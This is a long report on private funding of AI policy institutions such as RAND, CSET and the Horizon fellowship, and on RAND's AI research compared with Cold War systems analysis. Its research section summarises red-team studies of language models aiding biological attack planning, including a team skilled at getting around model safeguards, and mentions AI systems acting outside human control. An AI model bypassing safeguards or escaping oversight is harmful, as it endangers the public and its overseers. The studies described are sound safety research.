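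Canary's donors chose the subject of the work as well as the institution that would do it. RAND's *Canary* describes a program to develop ways of evaluating AI models before their release, combined with research on biosecurity. The funding is much larger than any single gift from Open Philanthropy, but RAND has less freedom in how it uses the money. Together with Tallinn's grant and the six gifts, the known private money for AI at RAND comes to about $54 million since April 2023.

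The accounts also show that one donor, whom RAND does not name, accounted for about $35 million, or about 68 percent, of the money pledged but not yet paid at the end of September 2025. A year earlier, two donors together accounted for 57 percent of a smaller total. RAND counts an unconditional pledge as income when the donor makes it, even if the money will arrive over several years, so part of the $96.7 million was not yet available to spend.

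Donors also seem to have supported RAND as a whole, not just its work on AI. Unspent gifts reserved for its division on global and emerging risks, which includes its AI centers, rose from $8.6 million to $18.6 million over the year. Unspent gifts for general support rose by more, from $18.4 million to $42.2 million. These are year-end balances, so they exclude gifts RAND had already spent.

RAND's income from contracts in which a client pays for a study fell by about 5 percent, from $353 million to $335 million, while its research grants rose. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its contract and grant revenue in the United States, up from 89 percent the year before. Federal cuts may have reduced RAND's work, but they had not made it less dependent on federal money by September 2025.

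RAND's costs were a more immediate problem, rising by $80 million, or 17 percent, in a year when contract and grant income did not rise. Gifts covered much of the gap, but the part of the budget without donor restrictions still ended the year with a $13.3 million deficit before some smaller adjustments.

On October 21, 2025, three weeks into the new fiscal year, RAND laid off more than 11 percent of its staff. Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce* notes that RAND's spokesman gave no reason. Surf Santa Monica (2025) later reported 192 layoffs, 73 of them at the headquarters. Those laid off there included policy analysts, social scientists and engineers. RAND was already planning to lease or sell the headquarters building, where only about a quarter of its local employees worked on a given day. RAND still owed $85 million on the bonds that had paid for the building.

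RAND was also trying to protect its federal income. It paid the firm Mercury several hundred thousand dollars to lobby on homeland security research, according to Legis1, which reports on lobbying disclosures. The arrangement ended in 2026.

RAND's donations nearly tripled just before it laid off a tenth of its staff, but it couldn't use all of that money freely. Money that a donor has reserved for AI can't pay an education researcher whose federal contract has ended, and money promised for 2027 can't pay anyone in 2025. Early RAND could move people between work on bombers, economics and mathematics under one large contract. Matheny can do something similar with a discretionary gift, but only for a small part of his staff.

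## The new think tanks and the staff they place in government

In January 2019, four years before it gave RAND any money for AI, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch a new think tank, CSET, with Matheny as director. It also supported several institutes that other people had founded, and in 2022 it began paying for specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Funding think tanks and placing specialists in government both have Cold War counterparts. RAND's analysts first advised the Pentagon from outside, and in 1961 Robert McNamara hired some of them to work inside it.

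### CSET and its founding donor

The grantmakers explained this decision at much greater length than any of their later AI gifts to RAND. In Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, they predicted that governments would face growing demands to act on AI, and that the effects would depend on details nobody could foresee. They also thought national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of rivals, because a technological lead doesn't prevent accidents and racing for one might cause them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had made this argument in a report that Open Philanthropy helped publicize.

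The grantmakers had doubts too. They thought advice about a poorly understood technology might come too early to be useful, and that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that governments regulated it prematurely, which could do harm. Critics now accuse Open Philanthropy of pushing for regulation, but in 2019 it listed premature regulation as a risk. The grantmakers still considered the grant an excellent bet, given their policy of accepting many failures for a few large successes.

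Their last worry was that Matheny might leave. They believed he combined an interest in doing good cost-effectively with experience in the intelligence agencies "to a unique degree," and they would have to reconsider their support if he left.

Most of the people he recruited had similar government experience. Dewey Murdick, the head of data science, had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and at IARPA, which Matheny once directed. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's center for open sources. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and James Baker had been a military appeals judge. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy itself, after studying Chinese AI in Beijing. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown teacher who had written a book on cybersecurity and statecraft, joined as a faculty fellow.

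CSET specializes in using data to track technologies. Its analysts use publicly available information, much of it foreign, to follow research, investment and the movement of skilled workers. In *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick (2023) told senators that such monitoring could show a government which problems its rivals are paying to solve, where trained people go to work, and which points in a supply chain it could use against others or needs to protect. CSET already publishes a searchable map of scientific research. According to the CSET annual report for 2025, a successor called ATLAS will use language models to sort research papers and identify new areas of activity.

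By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. In CSET's announcement of its new funding, Murdick, by then its director, said researchers could choose the most important topics because they weren't tied to short-term projects. CSET had several years of money from a single source, and its staff could decide what to study within a broad field, which made it more like early RAND than RAND itself was by then. But unlike the Air Force, which funded RAND's early work, CSET's readers in government didn't pay for its reports.

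Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET after Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. It had already given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38.9 million over three years for general support. CSET put the new money at $42 million, which matches neither grant nor their sum. The three grants since 2019 total $101.9 million, which fits CSET's statement that its total had passed $100 million. The press figure of $97 million is the sum of the first grant, $55 million, and CSET's $42 million figure.

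Other donors have since joined, but none has given on this scale. CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by the size of their gifts and lists only Open Philanthropy above $10 million. Six others have given between $1 million and $10 million, among them Google's charitable arm, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and the data company Scale AI have given less. If the list covers all gifts since 2019, Open Philanthropy's share is between about 60 and 93 percent, depending on where the other donors' gifts fall within their brackets.

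CSET expected the 2021 grant to fund it through 2025. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* announced that Toner would replace Murdick on September 2, 2025, and she still had the interim title in the annual report. The institute has continued after the departures of its founder and his successor, but it has not yet shown that it could operate without its first donor's funding.

### CNAS, GovAI, IAPS and the Institute for Progress

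Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who had both worked in the Clinton administration's Pentagon, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2007 to study defense and foreign policy. Nobody in effective altruism had a part in founding it. Two years later Campbell and Flournoy both had senior jobs under President Obama, and several colleagues followed them into government. Danzig wrote his report on technological risk for CNAS.

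In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation published in October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had made several grants to CNAS for research on the dangers of advanced AI. One, in 2020, specifically funded the work of Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons and later advocated licenses for advanced AI. A CNAS spokeswoman told Politico that the center takes money from a wide range of sources and has no institutional positions. Scharre's views are therefore his own, though a grant to one researcher can affect which of a center's experts have time to write.

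The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is much closer to effective altruism. It began at Oxford in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others did much of the early academic work on human extinction, and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Open Philanthropy has been its main funder. GovAI studies how governments and companies could manage the most capable AI systems, and trains people to do this research. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a program in which newcomers from various professions spent June to August on supervised research projects. The program gives GovAI a presence in Washington, which its researchers once advised mostly from Britain.

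The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also came out of the movement. Its founders had worked on AI at Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes for effective-altruist donors, and set up the institute in 2023 with money from many of the same sources. IAPS concentrates on the security of advanced AI and competition with China. Its recruits have become more varied than its origins would suggest. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists senior fellows including a Marine Corps pilot who works on autonomous aircraft and a professor of public finance from Texas A&M University.

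Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney started the Institute for Progress in Washington in 2022 to speed up scientific and industrial innovation. The institute has argued for easier immigration for scientists, faster construction and better ways of funding research, and it came to AI largely through questions such as how to power new data centers. Open Philanthropy, which has funded the institute, also runs a program with similar aims called Abundance and Growth. A grant from Open Philanthropy can therefore reflect either a belief in faster growth or a fear of catastrophe.

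A list of Open Philanthropy's grantees is a poor guide to what the people it funds believe. CNAS and the Institute for Progress take its money but are not effective-altruist bodies, while GovAI and IAPS grew out of effective-altruist organizations. CSET is harder to classify, because a university runs it and former security officials staffed it, but its donors chose its first director partly because he shared their outlook.

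### Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Open Philanthropy's goals for its 2019 grant to CSET included preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community," as well as producing reports. By 2021 former CSET employees were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress, and some current employees were serving in government as temporary fellows.

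These temporary moves often rely on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. It suits jobs that need unusual skills and are hard to fill through ordinary hiring. The agency picks a person, then signs an agreement with them and their home institution that sets out the work, the length of the assignment and how the two sides split the cost. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The home institution usually keeps paying salary and benefits, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of this.

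Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founders, moved to the White House this way. By 2021 he was directing the center's CyberAI project, which studied the use of AI to attack and defend computer networks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on papers the newspaper got through a freedom of information request. They show that Matheny, by then in the White House, hired Buchanan under the Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying him, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

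Matheny selected Buchanan, taxpayers bore the cost, and Buchanan told the Examiner that he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. Open Philanthropy had no formal part in this, but it had paid for most of CSET, where Matheny and Buchanan became colleagues, and so had helped create the pool of people from which Matheny later hired. It was not the only funder, since Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a two-year grant for CyberAI.

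Buchanan's former boss chose him, which is common in Washington but makes his selection weaker evidence of official demand for CSET's expertise than if a stranger had chosen him. Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz objected to the use of the Act for AI staff. Buchanan replies that Congress passed it to bring in technical academics and that President Trump has also used it to hire AI experts.

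### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a yearly program that lends experts to government, which had previously happened only occasionally. Until they could establish a nonprofit and pay the fellows themselves, Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which set aside $2.9 million for it in 2022. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET. Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time.

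A Horizon fellow is a technology specialist whom the institute places in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Selection begins about a year before the job starts. According to Horizon's call for its 2027 group, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants answer written questions, then complete interviews, reference checks and a short paid test. Those who succeed train part-time from January to March, learning how the government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach the offices that interest them, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Interested offices then make offers, and most candidates get several.

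Host offices thus choose their fellows from a pool that Horizon has selected. Once the job starts in the summer, the host directs all of the fellow's work at no cost, because Horizon pays the fellow. Unlike Georgetown in Buchanan's case, Horizon has announced no arrangement for the government to reimburse it.

A Horizon fellow with at least three years of experience or a doctorate will earn $130,000 in 2027, plus $20,000 for benefits and professional development. Junior fellows, who may work only at think tanks, get a base salary of $78,000. For the first time, Horizon is also recruiting senior fellows, who typically have 12 or more years of experience, at $190,000 or more.

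People have disputed since the beginning whether Horizon picks fellows for their opinions. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows disagree about them. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," while also saying that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's description of the fellowship no longer has the earlier wording. In its 2026 call for applications, Horizon asks for knowledge of a technology and puts attitude and ability above formal credentials.

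The 2022 wording shows that the donor hoped to attract people who shared its concerns. It doesn't show that Horizon turned skeptics away, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. A program can lean in one direction without testing applicants' beliefs if the people who hear about it and want to apply already share an interest. Horizon would have to publish data on its applicants to settle the question.

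Its fellows reached important offices quickly. In October 2023, each of the three main lieutenants on AI legislation to Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Others worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, for committees in both chambers, and at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. RAND and CSET had fellows too. At least two fellows attended a closed meeting that September between senators and the heads of technology companies. Open Philanthropy's description of the job included drafting legislation, but several offices told Politico that senior staff supervised the fellows and that members made the decisions.

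The program has served both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with fellows at the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from about 85 a year earlier, and reported that over 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. Some stayed in the office that had hosted them, as the Senate Commerce Committee's first AI fellow did. Donors paid for what amounted to a trial period for these fellows, and taxpayers paid their salaries once the offices hired them.

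In 2026 Horizon added a faster program for people who already had policy experience. It sought specialists to work full-time on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible, according to the call carried by Opportunity Desk, a site that lists fellowships.

Horizon's funding has become harder to trace as it has grown. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures. More than half of the total came through organizations that manage donor-advised funds, such as the National Philanthropic Trust. Donors to these funds can recommend where their money goes without being named as the source in public filings. It is unclear whether Moskovitz and Tuna supplied any of this money. When Politico asked in 2023 what share of the budget still came from Open Philanthropy,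 Zwetsloot did not answer.

Outside fellowships existed before Horizon's. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has long sent scientists to Congress, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces that the program placed 15 technologists there in 2026 as part of its 16th group. Members of Congress accept these fellows because they have few experts of their own. In October 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, planned to be the first. In other offices, a legislative aide covers AI among several subjects and relies on briefings from committee staff.

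A fellow's formal rank is a poor measure of influence, because even the most junior person in an office may write the first draft of a bill if nobody else there understands its subject. Zwetsloot has said he would prefer agencies and Congress to have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hopes programs like his will one day be unnecessary.

### Matheny and Alstott between government and RAND

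Matheny has worked at most of the institutions discussed here. He directed IARPA, joined a congressional commission on AI in 2018 and founded CSET in January 2019. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held several senior posts in the Biden White House, covering technology and national security at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He took over at RAND in July 2022.

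Open Philanthropy began to fund AI work at RAND after Matheny, whom it trusted, moved there. RAND had worked on AI and national security for years without attracting a similar gift, so Matheny was probably the reason for the funding. But CSET kept its funding after he left, and donors could not have given him his White House job.

Jeff Alstott followed Matheny on a similar path. He managed research programs at IARPA, worked with Matheny in the White House and then moved to RAND as a senior information scientist, where he became the first director of the Technology and Security Policy Center.

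While he worked at RAND, Alstott also circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. On April 19, 2023, he emailed it to several people at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesman confirmed the email to Politico and said the plan wasn't final.

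Early RAND analysts often briefed officials privately, but usually as RAND's representatives and for the client that had paid for the study. Alstott circulated a personal proposal to legislators who had not commissioned it, though its recipients could hardly ignore that he worked for RAND.

That September, Alstott and Murdick testified at the same Senate hearing. Alstott spoke about existential risks from AI, particularly through biological weapons, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had added to his fear. Murdick was calmer, calling the threat from superintelligent systems "more nebulous" than present dangers such as better phishing attacks. He also thought news coverage might be exaggerating how much chatbots could help someone start a pandemic, since much of the same information was already online. He preferred requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders, which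 would stop attackers from getting the material even if they had found the information.

Both men came from institutes that had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy, and both had worked at IARPA. Murdick's testimony counts against the idea that the donor's emphasis on catastrophe determines what its grantees say. This was only one hearing, and the two did agree that biosecurity needed stronger rules. Still, if Open Philanthropy had wanted a single message from its grantees, it could easily have gotten one here.

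### McNamara's recruits from RAND

McNamara arrived at the Pentagon in January 1961 from the Ford Motor Company, where he had used statistics to manage, and he wanted people who could do the same for defense. Charles Hitch, who had led RAND's economics division, became comptroller with the rank of assistant secretary, which requires Senate confirmation. Alain Enthoven went to work under Hitch at 30 and ran systems analysis, a job that carried the rank of assistant secretary from 1965. Henry Rowen, also from RAND, took a senior post in the office that dealt with allies and arms control.

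Only a few other RAND analysts took jobs in the Defense Department, and some advised it from California. Enthoven's staff grew from a handful of people to more than a hundred by the late 1960s, but most of them had never worked at RAND.

Their power came from the budget. Defense then made up about half of federal spending, and each armed service had previously divided its share largely as it wished. Hitch grouped weapons by purpose, so the Air Force's bombers and missiles appeared in one program with the Navy's missile submarines. He also projected each program's cost several years ahead. McNamara could now ask whether another submarine would deter the Soviet Union more cheaply than another squadron of missiles. Enthoven's office drafted memoranda answering such questions and proposing how many of each to buy. A general who disagreed had to argue against the office's figures, often without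 any of his own.

Nobody working on AI policy has had a position like this. The table compares the RAND recruits with Buchanan and with Horizon's fellows.

| | RAND recruits, from 1961 | Buchanan, from 2021 | Horizon fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | McNamara and his deputies | Matheny, as a White House official | Horizon, then the host office |
| Who paid | The Pentagon | Georgetown, which the government reimbursed | Horizon |
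| Who supervised | McNamara | Senior White House staff | The host office |
| Usual rank | Assistant secretary or one level below | White House adviser | Temporary staff member |
| Numbers | A small group | One | More than 100, including alumni and those at think tanks |
| Power over budgets | Direct, across the department | None of his own | None |

Matheny comes closest to Hitch in rank, and his White House posts put him nearer to the president. A Biden adviser could also shape a policy that every agency had to follow. But the National Security Council and the science office coordinate other parts of the government and don't buy weapons or divide a department's money, so Matheny and Buchanan had to persuade the agencies that do.

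Horizon's fellows outnumber McNamara's recruits, and they work in both parties' offices and in many parts of the government. McNamara's recruits all depended on him, and their influence shrank once he left in 1968. A fellow who helps write a law may also have an effect that outlasts a change of administration. But no fellow can tell a general how many missiles to buy, and a host office that dislikes a fellow's advice can ignore it without losing money, since it isn't paying for the advice.

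The table leaves out an older parallel to Buchanan's arrangement. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, helped draft secret guidance for nuclear war plans while still a RAND employee. He had real influence on the document but no official rank. But the Pentagon was already RAND's client, so it paid for both the research and the advice.

Officials also left government for think tanks and universities. Rowen returned to RAND in 1967 as its president, and Hitch went on to lead the University of California. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, looked up 35 former Biden staff members who had worked on AI and found that most of the prominent ones had likewise gone to universities and think tanks, where they could wait for another administration to hire them.

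Horizon's new senior fellows, who start in 2027, may narrow the difference in rank, since the institute expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. They will still serve 12-month terms on a salary from a nonprofit. To hold Hitch's authority, a fellow would have to be nominated to a permanent post, confirmed by the Senate and paid from a federal budget.

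## What RAND studies about AI and how its methods compare with systems analysis

Enthoven's office used systems analysis to choose between missiles and submarines. RAND's best-known use of the method was the bomber-base study led by Albert Wohlstetter. As that study shows, the method required real alternatives and a measure of success that applied to all of them. Some of RAND's work on AI meets that standard, but much of it has a different aim.

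### The 1954 study of strategic air bases

Wohlstetter's team began work in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from Air Force headquarters staff. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked for faster results in 1952, according to RAND's introduction to a follow-up study, and the team finished the first phase in 1953. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), the full account, appeared in April 1954 and examined where to base the bombers the United States would have from 1956 to 1961.

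They compared four ways of basing and refueling bombers. In the first, which the Air Force planned to use, bombers would fight from advanced bases overseas. In the second, bombers would fight from overseas bases farther back. In the other two, bombers would stay at bases in the United States and refuel on the way to their targets, either in the air from tankers or on the ground at overseas stops.

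The team judged a base by its distance from the targets, from a good entry point into the enemy's defenses, from its own supplies, and from the places where the enemy could launch an attack on it. A base that does well on one of these distances often does badly on another. A base close to the targets saves fuel and can use cheaper, shorter-range bombers, but it may be far from its supplies and near Soviet airfields. The team estimated how these distances together affected the cost of extending a bomber's range, the cost of supplying the bases, and the number of bombers the United States would lose in the air and on the ground.

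These estimates let an analyst compare very different systems. He can set a budget and ask how much damage each could do after an attack on its bases, or set a required level of damage and ask what each would cost. He then changes the assumptions he is least sure of, such as how much warning the bombers would get, and checks whether the ranking changes.

The Air Force's plan had an advantage. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) pointed out in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. Suppose 100 bombers can fly 100 strikes from the United States or 250 from overseas. If a surprise attack destroys 60 of the overseas bombers before they take off, the other 40 can still fly 100 strikes, the same as an undamaged force at home. With heavier losses, the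 overseas force does worse. The timing of the strikes also matters, because being able to fly many missions later is of little use if the first few days decide the war.

The best system kept the bombers in the United States and refueled them on the ground overseas. Stationing them at advanced bases exposed the whole force to attack. Refueling in the air avoided this but required so many tankers that the same budget bought much less striking power. Bombers that landed overseas only to refuel were exposed for a few hours, and an attack on an empty refueling base would not destroy them.

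The team briefed the Air Staff and several commands at length, and the Air Force accepted the main recommendation. Many overseas bases became refueling stops. It is hard to say how much RAND influenced this change, because longer-range bombers and better tankers were on the way and would have made bases in the United States more attractive anyway.

The answer also soon became outdated. Two months before the full study appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the period they had studied. They called the paper a first and somewhat primitive look. They could reach its conclusion quickly because the team had stated the conditions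 its earlier answer depended on, and the new weapon removed one of them.

### RAND's two centers for advanced AI

Most of RAND's research on the dangers of advanced AI comes from two centers in its division for global and emerging risks, which was publishing by January 2024. The division's first two centers were Alstott's Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, which studied biological threats. RAND merged them on October 1, 2025, into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Its director is Sella Nevo, who had led a Google team that used machine learning to forecast floods.

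The second center began in December 2023 as the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative and is now the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, led by Joel Predd. It studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect relations between countries.

CAST studies the security of AI systems, their use in biology, the computing power and electricity they need, and laws to govern them. It is also building what RAND calls AI analysts, programs meant to do the center's research faster and on a larger scale. RAND's staff built a computer in the 1950s for a similar reason, when their studies needed more computing power than the available machines could provide.

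Unlike Wohlstetter's team, CAST's researchers often choose the question themselves. RAND says that much of the center's research is independently initiated and that donors support it. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes similar funding for the second center. Researchers can therefore study a danger before any agency asks about it. But the Air Force had ordered Wohlstetter's study and had to decide what to build, whereas there may be nobody in particular waiting for an answer about superintelligence.

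### Whether language models help plan a biological attack

In 2023 many people claimed that chatbots would help terrorists make biological weapons, but few had tested the claim. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* with a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. Because a chatbot adds little risk by repeating facts that are easy to find online, the exercise had to measure how much difference a model makes to someone who already has internet access.

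The main comparison involved twelve teams, three for each of four fictional situations. One team could use only the internet, the second also had a language model, and the third had the internet and a different model. Each team member could work up to 80 hours over a maximum of seven weeks. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale, but no one tried to carry them out.

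Plans from teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from teams with only the internet, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. Plans from teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher, and those from teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time.

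The exercise could not have detected a small effect. The average difference and the p-value imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so the models could have lowered scores by more than a point or raised them by about three-quarters of a point. The results make it unlikely that these models greatly improved the plans, but they don't rule out some help.

Differences between the teams also mattered. The highest score went to an extra team, outside the main comparison, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. The score could reflect what a determined user might get from a model, or the team may simply have been good at planning, and one team is too few to tell. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *rand report finds no effect of current llms on viability of*, Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who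 was on each team. They wanted future tests to involve more models and more researchers.

The post's writer had earlier shared claims that models did help with such attacks, and thought it important to publicize a negative result. RAND's donors were worried about this danger, but the exercise they helped make possible supported their concern less than they might have expected. Members of Congress later criticized how RAND had presented the research, but the published finding was not alarming.

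The following year, two RAND researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion by a different method. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models already on the market could guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. They disputed an assumption behind many reassuring studies, that such work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot easily put into words, such as sensing when a laboratory procedure is going wrong. If the assumption is right, a chatbot can't provide what an amateur lacks most.

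Brent and McKelvey offered two kinds of evidence against it. They described people without formal training who had done difficult technical work, including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011. They also broke weapons development into tasks, asked which ones a person could explain in text, and found that several models gave accurate guidance on an example. They wanted benchmarks organized around these tasks, though they thought better testing alone might not prevent a catastrophe.

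The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Mouton and colleagues compared people who had a model with people who did not, while Brent and McKelvey judged models' guidance without a comparison group. A model can give accurate instructions and still add little to what a search engine offers. It can also help someone working alone but fail to improve a plan that several capable people write together. Neither study observed anyone using the advice in a laboratory, where tacit knowledge would matter most.

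The models had also changed between the two studies, so some of the disagreement may reflect progress in AI. An outside review by Sara Hooker and others, several of them at the AI company Cohere, found the field immature. They wrote that much of the research was speculative or used weak methods, and that the available studies did not point to an immediate risk. Cohere sells language models and would benefit from that conclusion, but the criticism of methods applies to reassuring studies as well as alarming ones.

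RAND's researchers have since tested the models more directly. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried to replace some of the slow expert scoring with a program. A model could write relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, but the program struggled to judge things such as whether the steps were in the right order. The team said it needed to check the program's accuracy more rigorously before relying on it.

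In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialized biological software. The agents managed the first steps, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. The researchers recommended next testing the harder question of whether an agent can design something dangerous with such software.

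In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo says that models "couldn't really do much" when the center began testing them three years earlier. By July 2026, he says, they could work with automated laboratories to design and make several potentially concerning products from start to finish without a person, and they were getting closer to making pathogens on their own. The 2024 result therefore shows how much two 2023 models added to what people could already find on the internet, and it is no longer a reason to think that current models are safe.

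### Security levels for model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, and can also remove its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to prevent such theft. The study followed a 2023 interim report that Matheny co-wrote.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* starts from the attacker's abilities, as Wohlstetter's team did. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a supplier's software. It then describes five kinds of attacker, estimates which methods each could carry out, and proposes a security level to stop each kind of attacker.

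| Level | Attacker to stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers, on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

A company that protects itself against outside hackers may still be easy to steal from if any employee can copy the weights to a laptop. The levels help reveal such gaps because a defense qualifies for a level only if it covers every practical route open to an attacker at that level. The report also describes example systems that would roughly reach each level.

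Their estimates came from experts, documents and known attacks on other targets, and the experts had no record of attempts to steal frontier models to test them against. Firms have reasons to keep such attacks secret, and intelligence agencies will not announce their successes. The estimates are plausible, but nobody outside the companies and a few governments can check many of them.

The levels also leave out cost, which was half of what Wohlstetter's team compared. They show what a company must do to stop a particular attacker, but not whether reaching level 5 is worth the money and the delay. To judge that, an analyst would need the cost of each level, the chance of theft at each, and the harm a theft would do. The chance and the harm are very uncertain, and a company and a government would probably count the harm differently, since most of it might fall on people who are not the company's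 customers.

People who work on AI security have nevertheless adopted the report's vocabulary. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers published by the research group FAR.AI, assumes that most of the audience has read the report. In 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* took its name from the fifth level and began turning it into requirements for buildings and machines. The security levels are a narrow exception to Wallsten's complaint that AI policy lacks shared terms.

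Stealing the methods and know-how behind a model, like stealing its weights, can erase a lead in AI. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these secrets and identifies 44 ways to steal them. They are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. The report again defines five levels, this time using interviews, published literature and a search for gaps in existing protections. RAND calls the result "descriptive rather than prescriptive," and that description fits both reports.

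### Five problems and hundreds of games

Some of RAND's work on AI is meant to organize a debate before anyone has good data. The most widely used example is a list of five national security problems by Jim Mitre, the division's first director, and Predd. Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers.

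The five problems are a sudden, decisive weapon; a slower shift in power between countries; help for amateurs who want weapons of mass destruction; AI systems that act outside human control; and instability as countries race or fear that a rival will win. The list is mainly useful for showing how policies conflict. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to get a decisive weapon first may frighten its rivals and leave its own engineers less time to make the system controllable. Mitre and Predd don't calculate how much of one danger to accept to reduce another, so a reader who agrees with the list could still support almost any policy.

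Predd's center has tried to make these choices more concrete with crisis games. In each, participants act as the president's senior national security advisers and have about two hours to recommend a response to an emergency caused by advanced AI. By October 2025 the center had run 52 games on nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the organizers. He counted more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

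The published reports cover specific scenarios. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten games in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four games called *Robot Insurgency*. The newest report, by Sytsma (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 games in which AI disrupts the economy. It lists the preparations that players wished the government had made.

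In a scenario called *Two Moonshots*, the players' advice depended heavily on how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought was left (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Two officials who recommend opposite policies may therefore agree about the stakes but disagree about the timing. Andrew Marshall valued RAND's early war games because they made decision makers notice such assumptions.

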